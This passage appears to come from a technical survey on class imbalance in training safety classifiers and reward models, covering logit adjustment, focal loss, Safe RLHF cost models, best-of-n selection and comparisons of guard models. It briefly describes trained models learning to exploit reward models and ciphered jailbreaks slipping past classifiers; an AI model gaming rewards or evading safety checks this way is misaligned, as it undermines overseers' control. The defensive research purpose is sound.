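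A developer who knows how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can choose the offset to match. If a miss is 20 times as bad and live traffic has the same 3% prevalence as the training data, the offset should be $\ln 20$, or 3.00. If the live prevalence is instead 0.1%, the offset should be about −0.4, which makes the classifier flag slightly less often than it would after ordinary training.

### Training with an offset or moving the threshold later

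Developers can also train with ordinary cross-entropy and add 3.48 to the logit afterwards, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. Menon and colleagues show that adjusting the logit during training gives the same result as adjusting it afterwards when the training problem has a single best solution. A neural network may settle on different solutions, so the timing of the adjustment can matter.

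With two classes, it probably matters little. Most classifiers add a trainable constant, called a bias, to the logit. For these classifiers, training with the offset is the same as lowering the bias by 3.48 at the start, training as usual, and adding 3.48 to every logit at the end, unless the developer also penalises large biases. The low starting bias avoids the early phase in which thousands of safe examples push every score down. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) recommends a similar start, with the rare class at a probability of about 1%, and reports that it made training more stable. Guard models that generate their verdict as text may have no such bias, and they start from whatever verdicts they gave before fine-tuning.

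Moving the threshold after training lets developers change it whenever the consequences of errors or the prevalence of unsafe examples change. *TWGuard* gives modest evidence that training on the original mix of labels does not harm the ranking. Chu and colleagues compared their guard model, trained with 7.2% unsafe examples, with a version trained on balanced data. The model trained on the original mix had higher precision at most levels of recall and a slightly higher AUPRC. This comparison tests balanced data rather than an adjusted loss, and only for one model.

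Developers should avoid applying an offset on top of balanced sampling, because this corrects for the same imbalance twice. In the running example, the two corrections together would make an ideal classifier flag anything with a risk above about 0.1%. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that adding balanced sampling to logit adjustment on an imbalanced CIFAR-100 raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4%. Accuracy on the most common classes fell from 62.4% to 48.7%, and overall accuracy also fell.

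The guarantee for logit adjustment also assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) found that they usually aren't by default. Menon and colleagues therefore suggest tuning $\tau$ when adjusting a trained model, although *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) proves that training with any value other than 1 loses the guarantee. For a yes-or-no classifier, tuning $\tau$ after training only moves the threshold, so a developer may as well tune the threshold directly. The method is more useful for a classifier that chooses among many harm categories, because it sets all the offsets at once.

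### When the model fits all its training data

Offsets fade over long training for the same reason as class weights. For an example that the model classifies correctly by a large margin $m$, the loss with a weight $w$, an added margin $a$ and a multiplying factor $k$ is approximately

$$\ell \approx w\,e^{a}\,e^{-km}.$$

The weight and the added margin only multiply the loss by a constant, which a network can cancel by increasing $m$ slightly. The factor $k$ scales the margin, so its effect grows with $m$. If unsafe examples have a smaller $k$ than safe ones, they need a proportionally larger margin to reach the same loss.

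Suppose the boundary can move between the nearest unsafe example and the nearest safe one, and only those two examples affect where it settles. The table shows where it would settle as the scores grow during training. The first option uses the offset of 3.48, and the second gives unsafe examples a $k$ that is 2.4 times smaller.

| Sum of the two margins | Unsafe and safe margins with the offset | Unsafe and safe margins with the factor |
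|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 and 1.5 | 6.4 and 3.6 |
| 200 | 103.5 and 96.5 | 141 and 59 |
| 2,000 | 1,003.5 and 996.5 | 1,411 and 589 |

The offset has a strong effect at first but eventually leaves the boundary almost halfway between the classes. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) proves the general result for linear classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly. As the scores grow without limit, weights and offsets stop affecting the boundary, and the ratio of the two factors sets the ratio of the margins.

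Early in training, the factor has the opposite effect. When all logits are near zero, $k$ also multiplies the gradient, so an unsafe example whose factor is 2.4 times smaller than a safe example's produces a gradient only 42% as large. Kini and colleagues therefore combine factors with offsets, which give the rare class more influence at the start, and call the combination the vector-scaling loss.

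In Kini and colleagues' tests on image networks, offsets helped more than the theory might suggest. On CIFAR-10 with a 100-fold imbalance, accuracy was 71.9% with ordinary training, 79.6% with factors alone, and 80.8% with offsets, whether or not factors were added. With a different pattern of imbalance, combining the two beat offsets alone by about one percentage point. They tuned the settings on the same images they used to measure the reported accuracy, which favours the loss with more settings to tune.

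Factors helped more with small groups. On the photographs of birds over land and water, Kini and colleagues gave each combination of bird and background its own factor and trained for 300 epochs. Accuracy on the worst group was 68.1% with ordinary training, 70.1% with offsets alone, 75.4% with factors, 75.2% with Group DRO, and 79.9% with factors and Group DRO together. A developer could similarly set factors by attack family, although with a very large margin around ten examples, the result would depend heavily on those ten labels being correct.

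A guard model that developers fine-tune for a few epochs may never reach the stage where the effect of offsets fades. A linear probe on a language model's activations is more likely to reach it. In the simulations by Kini and colleagues, a linear classifier could fit all its training data once it had about 45 inputs per 100 examples. A probe with several thousand inputs and 10,000 training conversations is near that ratio. Strong regularisation or early stopping would keep its scores small enough for an ordinary offset to work.

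### Focal loss weights by difficulty

Lin and colleagues designed focal loss for finding objects in photographs. Their detector examined about 100,000 candidate locations in each image, nearly all of them easy background. Each easy location had a small loss, but together these losses outweighed those from the few locations with an object. If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, focal loss is

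$$\ell = -(1-p_t)^{\gamma}\log p_t.$$

At $\gamma = 0$ this is cross-entropy, and higher values shrink the loss on easy examples more. Lin and colleagues got their best results with $\gamma = 2$. The share of the loss that remains understates an example's influence, because training depends on the gradient, and the factor $(1-p_t)^\gamma$ itself changes as $p_t$ changes. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, derive the share of the gradient that remains:

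$$g = (1-p_t)^\gamma - \gamma\,p_t(1-p_t)^{\gamma-1}\log p_t.$$

| Probability of the correct label | Loss kept at $\gamma = 2$ | Gradient kept at $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 0.74% |
| 0.90 | 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.70 | 9% | 24% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.30 | 49% | 99.6% |
| 0.05 | 90% | 119% |

Focal loss does not depend on class frequency. An unsafe example from a familiar attack family loses almost all its influence once the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95, just as an easy safe example does. A safe example, such as a novelist's question about poison, keeps nearly all of its gradient if the model gives it only a 30% chance of being safe. Focal loss therefore favours the unsafe class only to the extent that unsafe examples are harder, as they usually are early in training. Lin and colleagues add a separate class weight, $\alpha$, to account for rarity.

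Focal loss can make very little difference in ordinary classification. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Cao and colleagues, its error rate was 29.62%, compared with 29.64% for cross-entropy. Those tests had ten classes and lacked the thousands of trivial background examples per object found in Lin and colleagues' object detection problem. Live traffic resembles the detection problem more closely, since most conversations are obviously harmless, but a curated training set may have fewer easy examples.

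The setting of $\gamma$ also matters. *Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026), a study of attacks on computer networks, got its best trade-off at $\gamma = 1.5$. Precision fell sharply near $\gamma = 3$, and combining focal loss with oversampling made the results worse. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025) compared five focal-loss settings against class weights in 30 training runs on detecting software flaws. It found focal loss sensitive to its settings and adopted class weights.

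### Wrong labels and distorted probabilities

A mislabelled example affects training in the same way as a very hard one. Lin and colleagues describe focal loss as the opposite of a robust loss, which is designed to reduce the influence of outliers. Suppose the model gives the 300 real unsafe conversations a 90% probability of harm, and gives 5% to another 97 that annotators wrongly marked as unsafe. The wrong labels account for about 75% of the total gradient towards "unsafe" with cross-entropy, and 99% with focal loss at $\gamma = 2$.

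Margins are vulnerable in a different way, because a class's margin depends on the example nearest the boundary. One safe conversation mislabeled "unsafe" can therefore determine where the boundary goes. The offset in logit adjustment depends only on class counts, so it changes little, falling from 3.48 to 3.19 with 397 examples marked unsafe.

Focal loss also moves scores towards 50% without changing their order, so they can no longer be read directly as probabilities. Suppose 3% of a group of similar conversations are unsafe. An ideal model trained with cross-entropy would give each of them a score of 3%, but one trained with focal loss at $\gamma = 2$ would give each about 21%. If a developer then set the threshold at 5%, because a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier would flag every conversation with a true risk above about 0.03%.

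This distortion can be useful because large networks are often overconfident. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an image network for hundreds of epochs and found that cross-entropy made it increasingly confident in its mistakes, while focal loss limited this effect. Whether focal loss improves the probabilities of a guard model trained for three epochs depends on how overconfident the model would be without it.

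Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant chosen on validation data, can correct either fault. In the 3% example, focal loss shrinks the logits by a factor of about 2.7, and the factor is almost the same at other risk levels. Developers can then apply the usual correction for prevalence.

### Tests on safety classifiers

No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to compare LDAM, logit-adjusted loss or multiplicative factors with ordinary training on a safety classifier. *SafeDream* (2026), a system for detecting jailbreaks before the model complies, uses a margin term to separate the risk scores of attacks from those of harmless conversations, but it doesn't test whether a rarer class needs a larger margin.

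Focal loss has a little more evidence. Mishra and colleagues compared it with five other training strategies and selected it for one of their five classifiers. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, used it for a Polish classifier with 124 million parameters that detects hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. They set $\gamma$ to about 1.57 after a search over training settings. They compared their model with a version trained on cross-entropy, but that version also lacked a penalty for predictions that change under dropout, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of focal loss.

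Their more informative test added per-class weights to the focal loss. The weights raised macro-F1 on data like the training set, but lowered both macro-F1 and the accuracy of the predicted probabilities on a separate set of 520 adversarial prompts. That set is small and 97% of it concerns crime, so the size of the drops is uncertain. The result still suggests that developers shouldn't choose a loss only by its score on data like the training set.

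### Attack families missing from the data

LDAM and logit adjustment assume, as the correction for prevalence does, that each class looks the same in deployment as in training. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that this assumption is doubtful for rare classes even without new attacks, because their few training examples may represent the class poorly.

Suppose every unsafe training example is role-play or a blunt command, and attackers start to hide requests in a cipher. If the model has no feature that separates the cipher messages from harmless ones, it will represent them like safe messages, and a wider margin around the known attacks won't cover them. An offset raises the scores of all conversations equally, so it doesn't separate the two groups. If the new attacks score like ordinary safe messages, a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate will catch about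 1% of them, and one that catches half of them will also flag about half of the safe traffic. Focal loss can't help either, because it increases the influence of hard training examples, and the training data contains no cipher attacks.

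## How does the imbalance appear in a reward model trained on preferences?

A reward model learns from preference pairs, as described earlier. Let $r(x,y)$ be its score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability $P$ that the preferred response $y_w$ beats the rejected one $y_l$, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

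$$P = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \ell = -\log P, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The gradient with respect to the score difference has size $1-P$, so a pair affects training a lot when the model ranks it wrongly and hardly at all when the model ranks it correctly with high confidence.

In preference data, the imbalance appears as a shortage of pairs in which one response wins because it is safer. In most pairs both responses are harmless, and the annotator chooses the clearer, more accurate or more complete one. A classifier's training set can contain 32 safe examples for every unsafe one, but preference data always has equal numbers of winners and losers because every pair has exactly one of each.

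### Which pairs carry information about safety

If 3% of completions are harmful and a developer draws the two responses in each pair independently, 5.8% of pairs (2 × 0.03 × 0.97) contain exactly one harmful response, 0.09% contain two and 94.1% contain none. Of 10,000 pairs, about 582 would compare a safe response with a harmful one.

Harmful responses cluster by prompt, which lowers this number. A request for a recipe almost never gets a harmful answer, while a good jailbreak may get one from most models. If the chance $p$ of a harmful response varies between prompts, with mean $\mu$, the share of pairs with exactly one harmful response is

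$$2\mu(1-\mu) - 2\,\text{Var}(p).$$

Suppose 90% of prompts never draw a harmful response and the other 10% draw one 30% of the time. The overall rate is still 3%, but only 4.2% of pairs contain one harmful response, and 0.9% contain two, ten times as many as before. In the extreme case, 3% of prompts would always draw a harmful response and the rest never would, so no pair would compare a safe response with a harmful one.

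The corpus of Mishra and colleagues, in which seven models answered the same 6,000 prompts, allows a rough check. Overall, 3.66% of responses were harmful. If harmful responses were independent, 7.1% of pairs would contain exactly one. The published counts of how many models responded harmfully to each prompt imply that the actual share is about half that, between 2.9% and 3.9%. Another 1.7% to 2.2% of pairs would contain two harmful responses. A reward model trained on these pairs can learn to prefer the less harmful answer, but if annotators simply pick the better-written one, it may learn to prefer competent help with a harmful request.

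Ordinary pairs can also work against safety, because annotators usually prefer a full answer to a refusal when the prompt is harmless. A reward model that sees mostly such pairs learns to reward full answers, and it has to learn the exception for harmful requests from a few hundred examples.

Developers therefore add safety pairs. For *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled 81,973 pairs from public datasets, of which 6,709 (8.2%) came from WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts with both refusals and compliant answers. They marked the refusal as preferred for harmful prompts and the compliant answer as preferred for harmless ones, so the rejected answers include needless refusals as well as harmful compliance. They left out prompts without an adversarial technique because an early version of their reward model, trained on the other datasets, already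 ranked most of those pairs correctly.

### A reward has no natural zero

It's tempting to use a reward model as a safety classifier by blocking every response with a score below some threshold. The Bradley-Terry loss gives no reason to expect this to work. Adding any number $c(x)$ to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every difference unchanged:

$$\big[r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

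The number can be different for each prompt. A model might score two harmful answers to a question about explosives at 1.2 and −0.8, and two harmless recipes at 0.4 and −1.6. The scores in each pair differ by 2, so both pairs have the same loss, but a threshold of 0 would allow one of the harmful answers and block one of the recipes. In practice, a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so its scores are usually comparable to some extent, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

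A developer can calibrate the scores by labelling a sample of responses as safe or harmful and fitting a curve from score to probability of harm. A single curve can correct for a constant shared by all prompts, but not for a constant $c(x)$ that varies by prompt. Subtracting the score of a standard refusal to the same prompt removes $c(x)$. The difference shows whether the reward model scores the response above the refusal, but it doesn't directly measure harm, because a clumsy but harmless answer might also score below the refusal.

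Keeping the scores within a fixed range doesn't solve the problem either. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on a family of open models from China, adds a penalty of

$$-\big(\log(r+5) + \log(5-r)\big)$$

with a weight of 0.02, to hold scores between −5 and 5. The penalty is lowest at $r=0$, so it pulls the scores towards zero and stops them from drifting between training runs. But zero is then just the middle of the scale. Harmless answers of average quality might sit there, or harmful answers of high quality.

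### Giving safety its own score

Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, is an early example of a model trained with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Because Meta trained the safety model mainly on safety comparisons, it did not have to learn from a few hundred relevant pairs among thousands of others. Meta also added a margin $m$ to the loss for both models:

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

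The margin was larger when annotators rated the preferred response as much better than the other. Like the classifier margins described earlier, it pushes the scores further apart, but its size doesn't depend on how rare the class is, so a safety pair gets a large margin only if the annotator considered the difference large.

With two scores, a developer must choose which one to use. Llama 2's training used the safety score if the prompt was marked as risky or if the safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.15. On Meta's own safety test set, that threshold flagged 55% of unsafe responses with a precision of 89%. The precision would be lower on data with a smaller share of unsafe responses. *InternLM2 Technical Report* describes a design that needs only one reward model, which receives a different instruction for each kind of preference, such as helpfulness or harmlessness.

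Later tests give little support to the margin itself. *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trained reward models to judge which of two exam-style questions is harder. A margin loss lowered accuracy from 70.69% to 70.38% when the model could read the passage behind the questions, and from 63.66% to 62.39% when it couldn't. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared the plain Bradley-Terry loss with several alternatives, including focal and hinge losses, and found that the plain loss consistently did best. Neither study measured the effect on rare harmful responses, where a margin might behave differently.

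*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) supplies the missing zero. Its cost model gives each response a cost $C$ that should be positive for harmful responses and negative for safe ones. If $y_a$ is the more harmful response of a pair and $y_b$ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_a) - C(x,y_b)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_a C(x,y_a)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_b C(x,y_b)\big),$$

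where $s$ is 1 for a response that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The other two are the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary safety classifier, with the cost as its logit.

The added terms make every response informative, including those in pairs where both are safe or both harmful. They also bring back the original label imbalance. The 10,000 pairs in the example contain 20,000 responses, of which about 600 are harmful, so the earlier methods of weighting by label apply again. The meaning of a zero cost also depends on the share of harmful responses in the training data, so costs need the same prevalence correction as a classifier's scores.

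The language model is then trained to earn a high reward while keeping its average cost below a limit. The average can stay below the limit even if a few responses are harmful. For example, if 97% of responses have a cost of −2 and the other 3% are clearly harmful, with a cost of 5, the average is −1.79, which would satisfy a limit of zero.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, combine ranking with absolute scores in a reward model for systems that read images as well as text. GPT-4o annotated each response five times for helpfulness and harmlessness, on scales from −2 to 2, and the majority vote became the label. It also chose how much each quality should count for the question at hand. The reward model outputs a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score and a weighted overall score. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector of these three outputs, $\mathbf{s}$ the vector of labels and $r_w$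 the overall score, the loss is

$$L = -(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r_w(x,y_w)-r_w(x,y_l))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \mathbf{r}(x,y)-\mathbf{s}\rVert^2\big].$$

The constant $\lambda$ balances the two terms. Most pairs with a large difference in score went into the ranking term, while the squared-error term used a sample balanced by response length and category.

On pairs whose labels differed by at least 2 points, this model ranked overall quality correctly 96.3% of the time. A version that learned the separate scores first and combined them in a second stage was right 85.5% of the time, and a version with a single output was right 79.1% of the time. For harmlessness alone, the joint model was right 92.6% of the time and the two-stage model 87.9%. These results favour learning the scores together, but all three versions were trained with squared error, so the comparison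 doesn't show what the absolute scores contribute. The training and validation labels came from the same annotation process, so the accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4o.

A model trained with squared error can also reach a low loss without learning to recognize rare harmful responses. If 97% of responses have a harmlessness label of 2 and 3% have a label of −2, a model that gives every response a score of 1.88 has a mean squared error of only 0.47. Balancing by category helps only if the harmful responses are concentrated in categories that would otherwise be small.

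### Concentrating on difficult pairs

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* also adapts focal loss to ranking. Its training data held up to 2.4 million pairs, many of them easy, and the loss is meant to stop the model from overfitting to those:

$$\ell = -\Big(1 - 2\max\big(0,\,P-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^{\gamma}\log P.$$

When the model ranks a pair wrongly, $P$ is below one half, so the factor in front is 1 and the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. When it ranks the pair correctly, the factor simplifies to $\big(2(1-P)\big)^\gamma$, which at the default $\gamma = 2$ is four times the factor in the original focal loss. The effect on training again depends on the gradient, which the table compares with that of the Bradley-Terry loss.

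| Probability of the preferred response | Loss kept | Gradient kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.60 | 64% | 162% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 4% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1% | 2.9% |

The formula doesn't depend on whether a pair concerns safety. A blunt refusal paired with step-by-step instructions for a bomb is an easy comparison, and once the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.95, the pair loses 97% of its already small gradient. Many ordinary pairs are matters of taste, and the model may never get beyond 0.6 on them, where the gradient increases by about 60%. If the rare safety pairs are mostly obvious ones, this loss reduces their share of the training signal. It helps with safety only when the safety pairs are harder than the rest, for example because the harm is disguised.

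*FocalPO* (2025) does the opposite. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, by multiplying the loss by $P^\gamma$. This reduces the weight of pairs the model ranks wrongly, while pairs it ranks correctly keep most of theirs. That makes sense if the wrongly ranked pairs are mostly mislabelled or impossible to learn. But the model also starts out wrong on pairs containing a rare kind of harmful response, and with $\gamma = 1$ such a pair with $P = 0.2$ would keep only a fifth of its loss. The better of the two losses for safety therefore depends on why the model gets pairs wrong, which a developer can find out by reading a sample of them.

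### When one group supplies most of the preferences

Preference data can also be unbalanced in who provides it. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies simulated annotators who want different things but share a safety rule. In one of its six control tasks, some annotators want a robot to stand still and others want it to move quickly, but all want it to stay out of a forbidden area.

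They prove that, with unlimited data and a large enough penalty for unsafe behaviour, every annotator prefers any safe trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) to any unsafe one, so a single reward model learns to do the same. Where annotators disagree, a large group can determine the model's ranking. Their proof implies that, in the idealised case of 100 trajectories, a group with 91% of the data decides the order of any disputed pair that it ranks at least ten places apart.

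To test this, Lin and Brown took 10,000 sets of 16 comparisons from one group and 1,000 from each of the others. They trained one reward model on all of them, added its score to the reward for a new task in ten proportions, and averaged the results. In the table, a task reward of 1 matches a system with access to the true safety rule, and a safety cost of 1 matches a system trained on the task alone.

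| Training of the final policy | Task reward, balanced | Task reward, unbalanced | Safety cost, balanced | Safety cost, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On stored data | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| With new interaction | 1.15 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

The imbalance clearly hurt task performance, but the evidence that it hurt safety is weak. Safety cost rose only with stored data, and about three quarters of that rise came from one of the six tasks. In that task, the cost went from 0.03 to 0.47, with a standard deviation of 0.47 over three runs. Lin and Brown also checked the reward model directly in two tasks and found that it still scored safe trajectories above unsafe ones, though it overrated trajectories that the majority liked.

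The paper's alternative learns a separate behaviour for each kind of preference, then picks among them for the new task. With stored data, its safety cost was 0.02 with balanced groups and 0.03 or 0.04 with unbalanced ones, depending on the version. Another comparison in the paper supports the approach of *Safe RLHF*. When the simulated annotators judged only safety, adding the resulting score to the task reward gave a task reward of 1.04 and a safety cost of 0.01. With mixed preferences and equal weight on the two rewards, the task reward was 0.82 and the safety cost was 0.05.

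These experiments don't test rare harm, because unsafe behaviour was common in their data. Half of the training that produced the stored trajectories ignored the safety rule. A small language experiment used 5,000 pairs of responses about pets, with harmful text inserted into one response in about half of the pairs, almost nine times the 5.8% in the example at the start. The experiments show what happens when one group's goals dominate and everyone agrees about safety. If only a minority of annotators penalised harmful answers and the rest preferred whatever was most helpful, the same theory suggests that the majority could outweigh the safety preference.

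### Learning how much each pair should count

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) replaces hand-chosen weights with learned ones. A developer supplies a small, trusted target set of preference pairs. The method trains a reward model on the large dataset with the current weights and calculates how the loss on the target set would change if each training pair counted slightly more or less. It raises the weights of pairs that reduce this loss, lowers the weights of pairs that increase it, and repeats. The training loss is still Bradley-Terry, with each pair's loss multiplied by its weight.

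The main training set held 155,577 comparisons from users of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. One target set covered science, mathematics and programming, with 6,796 pairs for learning the weights and another 6,796 for testing. The learned weights reduced the test loss from 0.663 to 0.557. Giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred results in a loss of 0.693, so the unweighted model was only slightly better than guessing there. In other tests, the method usually undid the damage from adding pairs that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users.

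Learning the weights takes a lot of computation, but they can be reused. Driss and colleagues learned them with a reward model of half a billion parameters, and the same weights also improved models with up to 7 billion. A version with 4,609 learned parameters computes the weight from the text of a pair, and it worked on pairs it hadn't seen.

The method could plausibly help when safety pairs are rare. In one experiment, the team split a fixed supply of science pairs, using 250 as the target set and adding the rest to the training data. At every supply size tested, this gave a lower test loss than adding all the pairs to the training data. A developer with a few thousand safety pairs could try the same split. But none of the target sets concerned safety, and none of the experiments varied the share of harmful responses. Weights can only emphasise pairs already in the training data, so with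 582 relevant pairs in 10,000, the model could still memorise them. The weights would also favour the kinds of harm included in the target set.

One experiment is relevant to the missing zero. The team ranked language models by the average reward of their responses and compared this ranking with the one from human votes. The rank correlation was 0.541 with ordinary training and 0.625 with weights learned for this purpose. Pairwise training optimizes only comparisons within a prompt, so averages across prompts can be much less reliable, although other errors in the reward model probably also contributed to the mismatch.

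### Rare errors under optimisation

A classifier that misjudges one harmful response in a hundred lets that one through. The same error in a reward model can have much larger consequences, because developers use the scores to select a language model's responses or to train the model, and both processes search for the highest-scoring responses.

Best-of-$n$ selection is the simplest example. A language model writes $n$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Suppose 3% of responses are harmful, and the reward model correctly scores 99% of these below every safe response but wrongly scores the other 1% above every safe response. Overrated harmful responses are then 0.03% of all responses. If the draws are independent, the chance of returning a harmful response is as follows.

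| Responses to choose from | Chance that the chosen one is harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.15% |
| 4 | 0.12% |
| 16 | 0.48% |
| 64 | 1.9% |
| 256 | 7.4% |
| 1,024 | 26% |

Choosing the highest-scoring response from a few candidates makes the system much safer, because the reward model rejects nearly all the harmful ones. With more candidates, there is more likely to be a harmful response that the reward model overrates, and the system returns that response whenever it appears. At 256 candidates, the system is less safe than with no reward model. Underrating a few safe responses does little damage, because the system returns other safe ones instead.

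Reinforcement learning can amplify an error further. Developers usually add a penalty, with coefficient $\beta$, for moving away from the original language model $\pi_0$. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If one type of response scores $\delta$ higher than all others, its odds increase by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. A type that starts at 0.03% of responses reaches about 4% when $\delta/\beta$ is 5, 47% when it is 8 and 87% when it is 10. InternLM2 used a penalty coefficient of 0.01, so a lead of 0.1 on a scale from −5 to 5 would be enough to bring $\delta/\beta$ to 10.

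Real training stops well short of this ideal policy, and it can reinforce only the responses that the model produces. InternLM2's training used about 200,000 prompts. With one response to each, a type of response that the model produces 0.03% of the time would appear about 60 times if that rate didn't change. That may be enough for the model to start producing it more often, which would give training more examples to reinforce.

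This amplification also makes errors easier to find. After each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, the InternLM2 team looked for ways the model had learned to exploit the reward, and built preference pairs from responses written early and late in the round. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report*, adding 20 to 100 such pairs was enough to largely stop a given exploit. Wen and colleagues applied a similar idea in advance by replacing 10% of the rejected responses in their ranking data with formulaic text that had fooled a simpler reward model. Both methods depend on someone recognising the exploit. Reviewers can easily spot a repeated stock phrase, but they may mistake a subtly dangerous medical answer for an improvement.

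### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared losses on RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of prompts that each have one preferred and one rejected response. A reward model's accuracy is the share of prompts for which it scores the preferred response higher. The safety part has 740 pairs. In 490 of them a refusal should score higher than a harmful answer, and in the other 250 an answer to a harmless question with alarming wording should score higher than a refusal. Including both kinds of pairs exposes models that reward every refusal as well as those that reward every answer.

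Its 2025 successor, RewardBench 2, is harder because the reward model usually has to pick the best of four responses. Both benchmarks fix the proportion of harmful responses for each prompt, so their scores don't show how a model would do when one response in a thousand is harmful, or when it has to choose from hundreds of candidates.

The number of pairs also limits what we can conclude from a good score. A reward model that ranked all 490 refusals correctly could still, at 95% confidence, overrate up to about 0.6% of harmful responses. If 3% of responses were harmful and those 0.6% scored above every safe alternative, best-of-256 selection would return a harmful response about 4.5% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because a response can outscore one refusal without outscoring every safe answer. A more direct test would have a language model write hundreds of responses to each prompt,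 have the reward model pick the best from increasingly large sets of them, and have people check how often its pick is harmful.

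## Which remedies worked when they were compared on safety data?

Few studies have compared these remedies on safety data, and their recommendations conflict. Their test sets often contain only one or two hundred unsafe cases, and several studies compare models at a fixed threshold, where a remedy can look good or bad just because it makes the model flag more examples.

### Six strategies for five classifiers

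Mishra and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They fine-tuned five classifiers on their corpus of prompts paired with responses from seven language models, and tried six strategies: plain cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. About 1,090 of the 29,710 training pairs were harmful. They chose the strategy for each classifier using a validation set of 5,236 pairs, about 190 of them harmful.

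The strategy with the highest validation recall was chosen. If others were within 0.02 of that recall, the one with the highest F1 among them was chosen instead. Each classifier's final threshold was the one that gave the highest F1 on the validation set. The table gives the results on the test set, with the response included in the input.

| Classifier | Chosen strategy | AUPRC before fine-tuning | AUPRC after | Recall | F1 |
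|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 0.252 | 0.885 | 0.876 | 0.807 |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 0.099 | 0.706 | 0.715 | 0.654 |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 0.615 | 0.685 | 0.759 | 0.655 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Plain cross-entropy | 0.076 | 0.683 | 0.755 | 0.695 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | Oversampling | 0.357 | 0.646 | 0.751 | 0.675 |

The paper's results table doesn't establish that a weighted loss works best, because it includes only the chosen strategy for each classifier and so doesn't show how much any strategy gained over plain training. Llama Guard, trained with a weighted loss, had an AUPRC 0.2 higher than WildGuard's. Both are generative guard models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the team fine-tuned both with QLoRA, which saves memory by training a small set of added parameters. The weighted loss could be responsible for the difference, or Llama Guard could have adapted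 better to the new labels. Llama Guard's score with plain cross-entropy would help to settle this, but the table doesn't include it.

Mishra and colleagues write that plain fine-tuning doesn't work well with so few harmful pairs, but they chose it for DeBERTa under their own selection rule. DeBERTa did about as well as the three classifiers that used oversampling or focal loss. The team released its data and code, so other researchers could train the missing combinations.

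The choices may be mostly noise. With about 190 harmful validation pairs, a recall of 85% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, and the 0.02 tie margin is about four pairs. In the table, one strategy wins twice and three others win once each. If all six strategies were equally good and chance picked the winner for each classifier, this pattern would occur 46% of the time, more often than any other.

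Choosing by recall also favours strategies that make a classifier flag more examples. Setting every threshold by F1 beforehand would only reduce this bias, because F1 often changes little over a wide range of thresholds around its peak, so two equally good classifiers can have quite different recall. The paper doesn't specify which threshold the selection used.

### Natural and balanced training data

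Chu and colleagues compared training mixes directly, using Llama Guard 3 and prompts from Taiwan. They trained their main model, TWGuard, on 16,267 prompts, of which 7.2% were unsafe, a share they call natural. They also trained two balanced versions, one with the unsafe prompts that a language model had written and one without them.

| Training data | Prompts | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 | AUPRC |
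|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2% unsafe | 16,267 | 0.992 | 0.940 | 0.2% | 0.965 | 0.970 |
| 50% unsafe | 2,336 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.9% | 0.962 | 0.950 |
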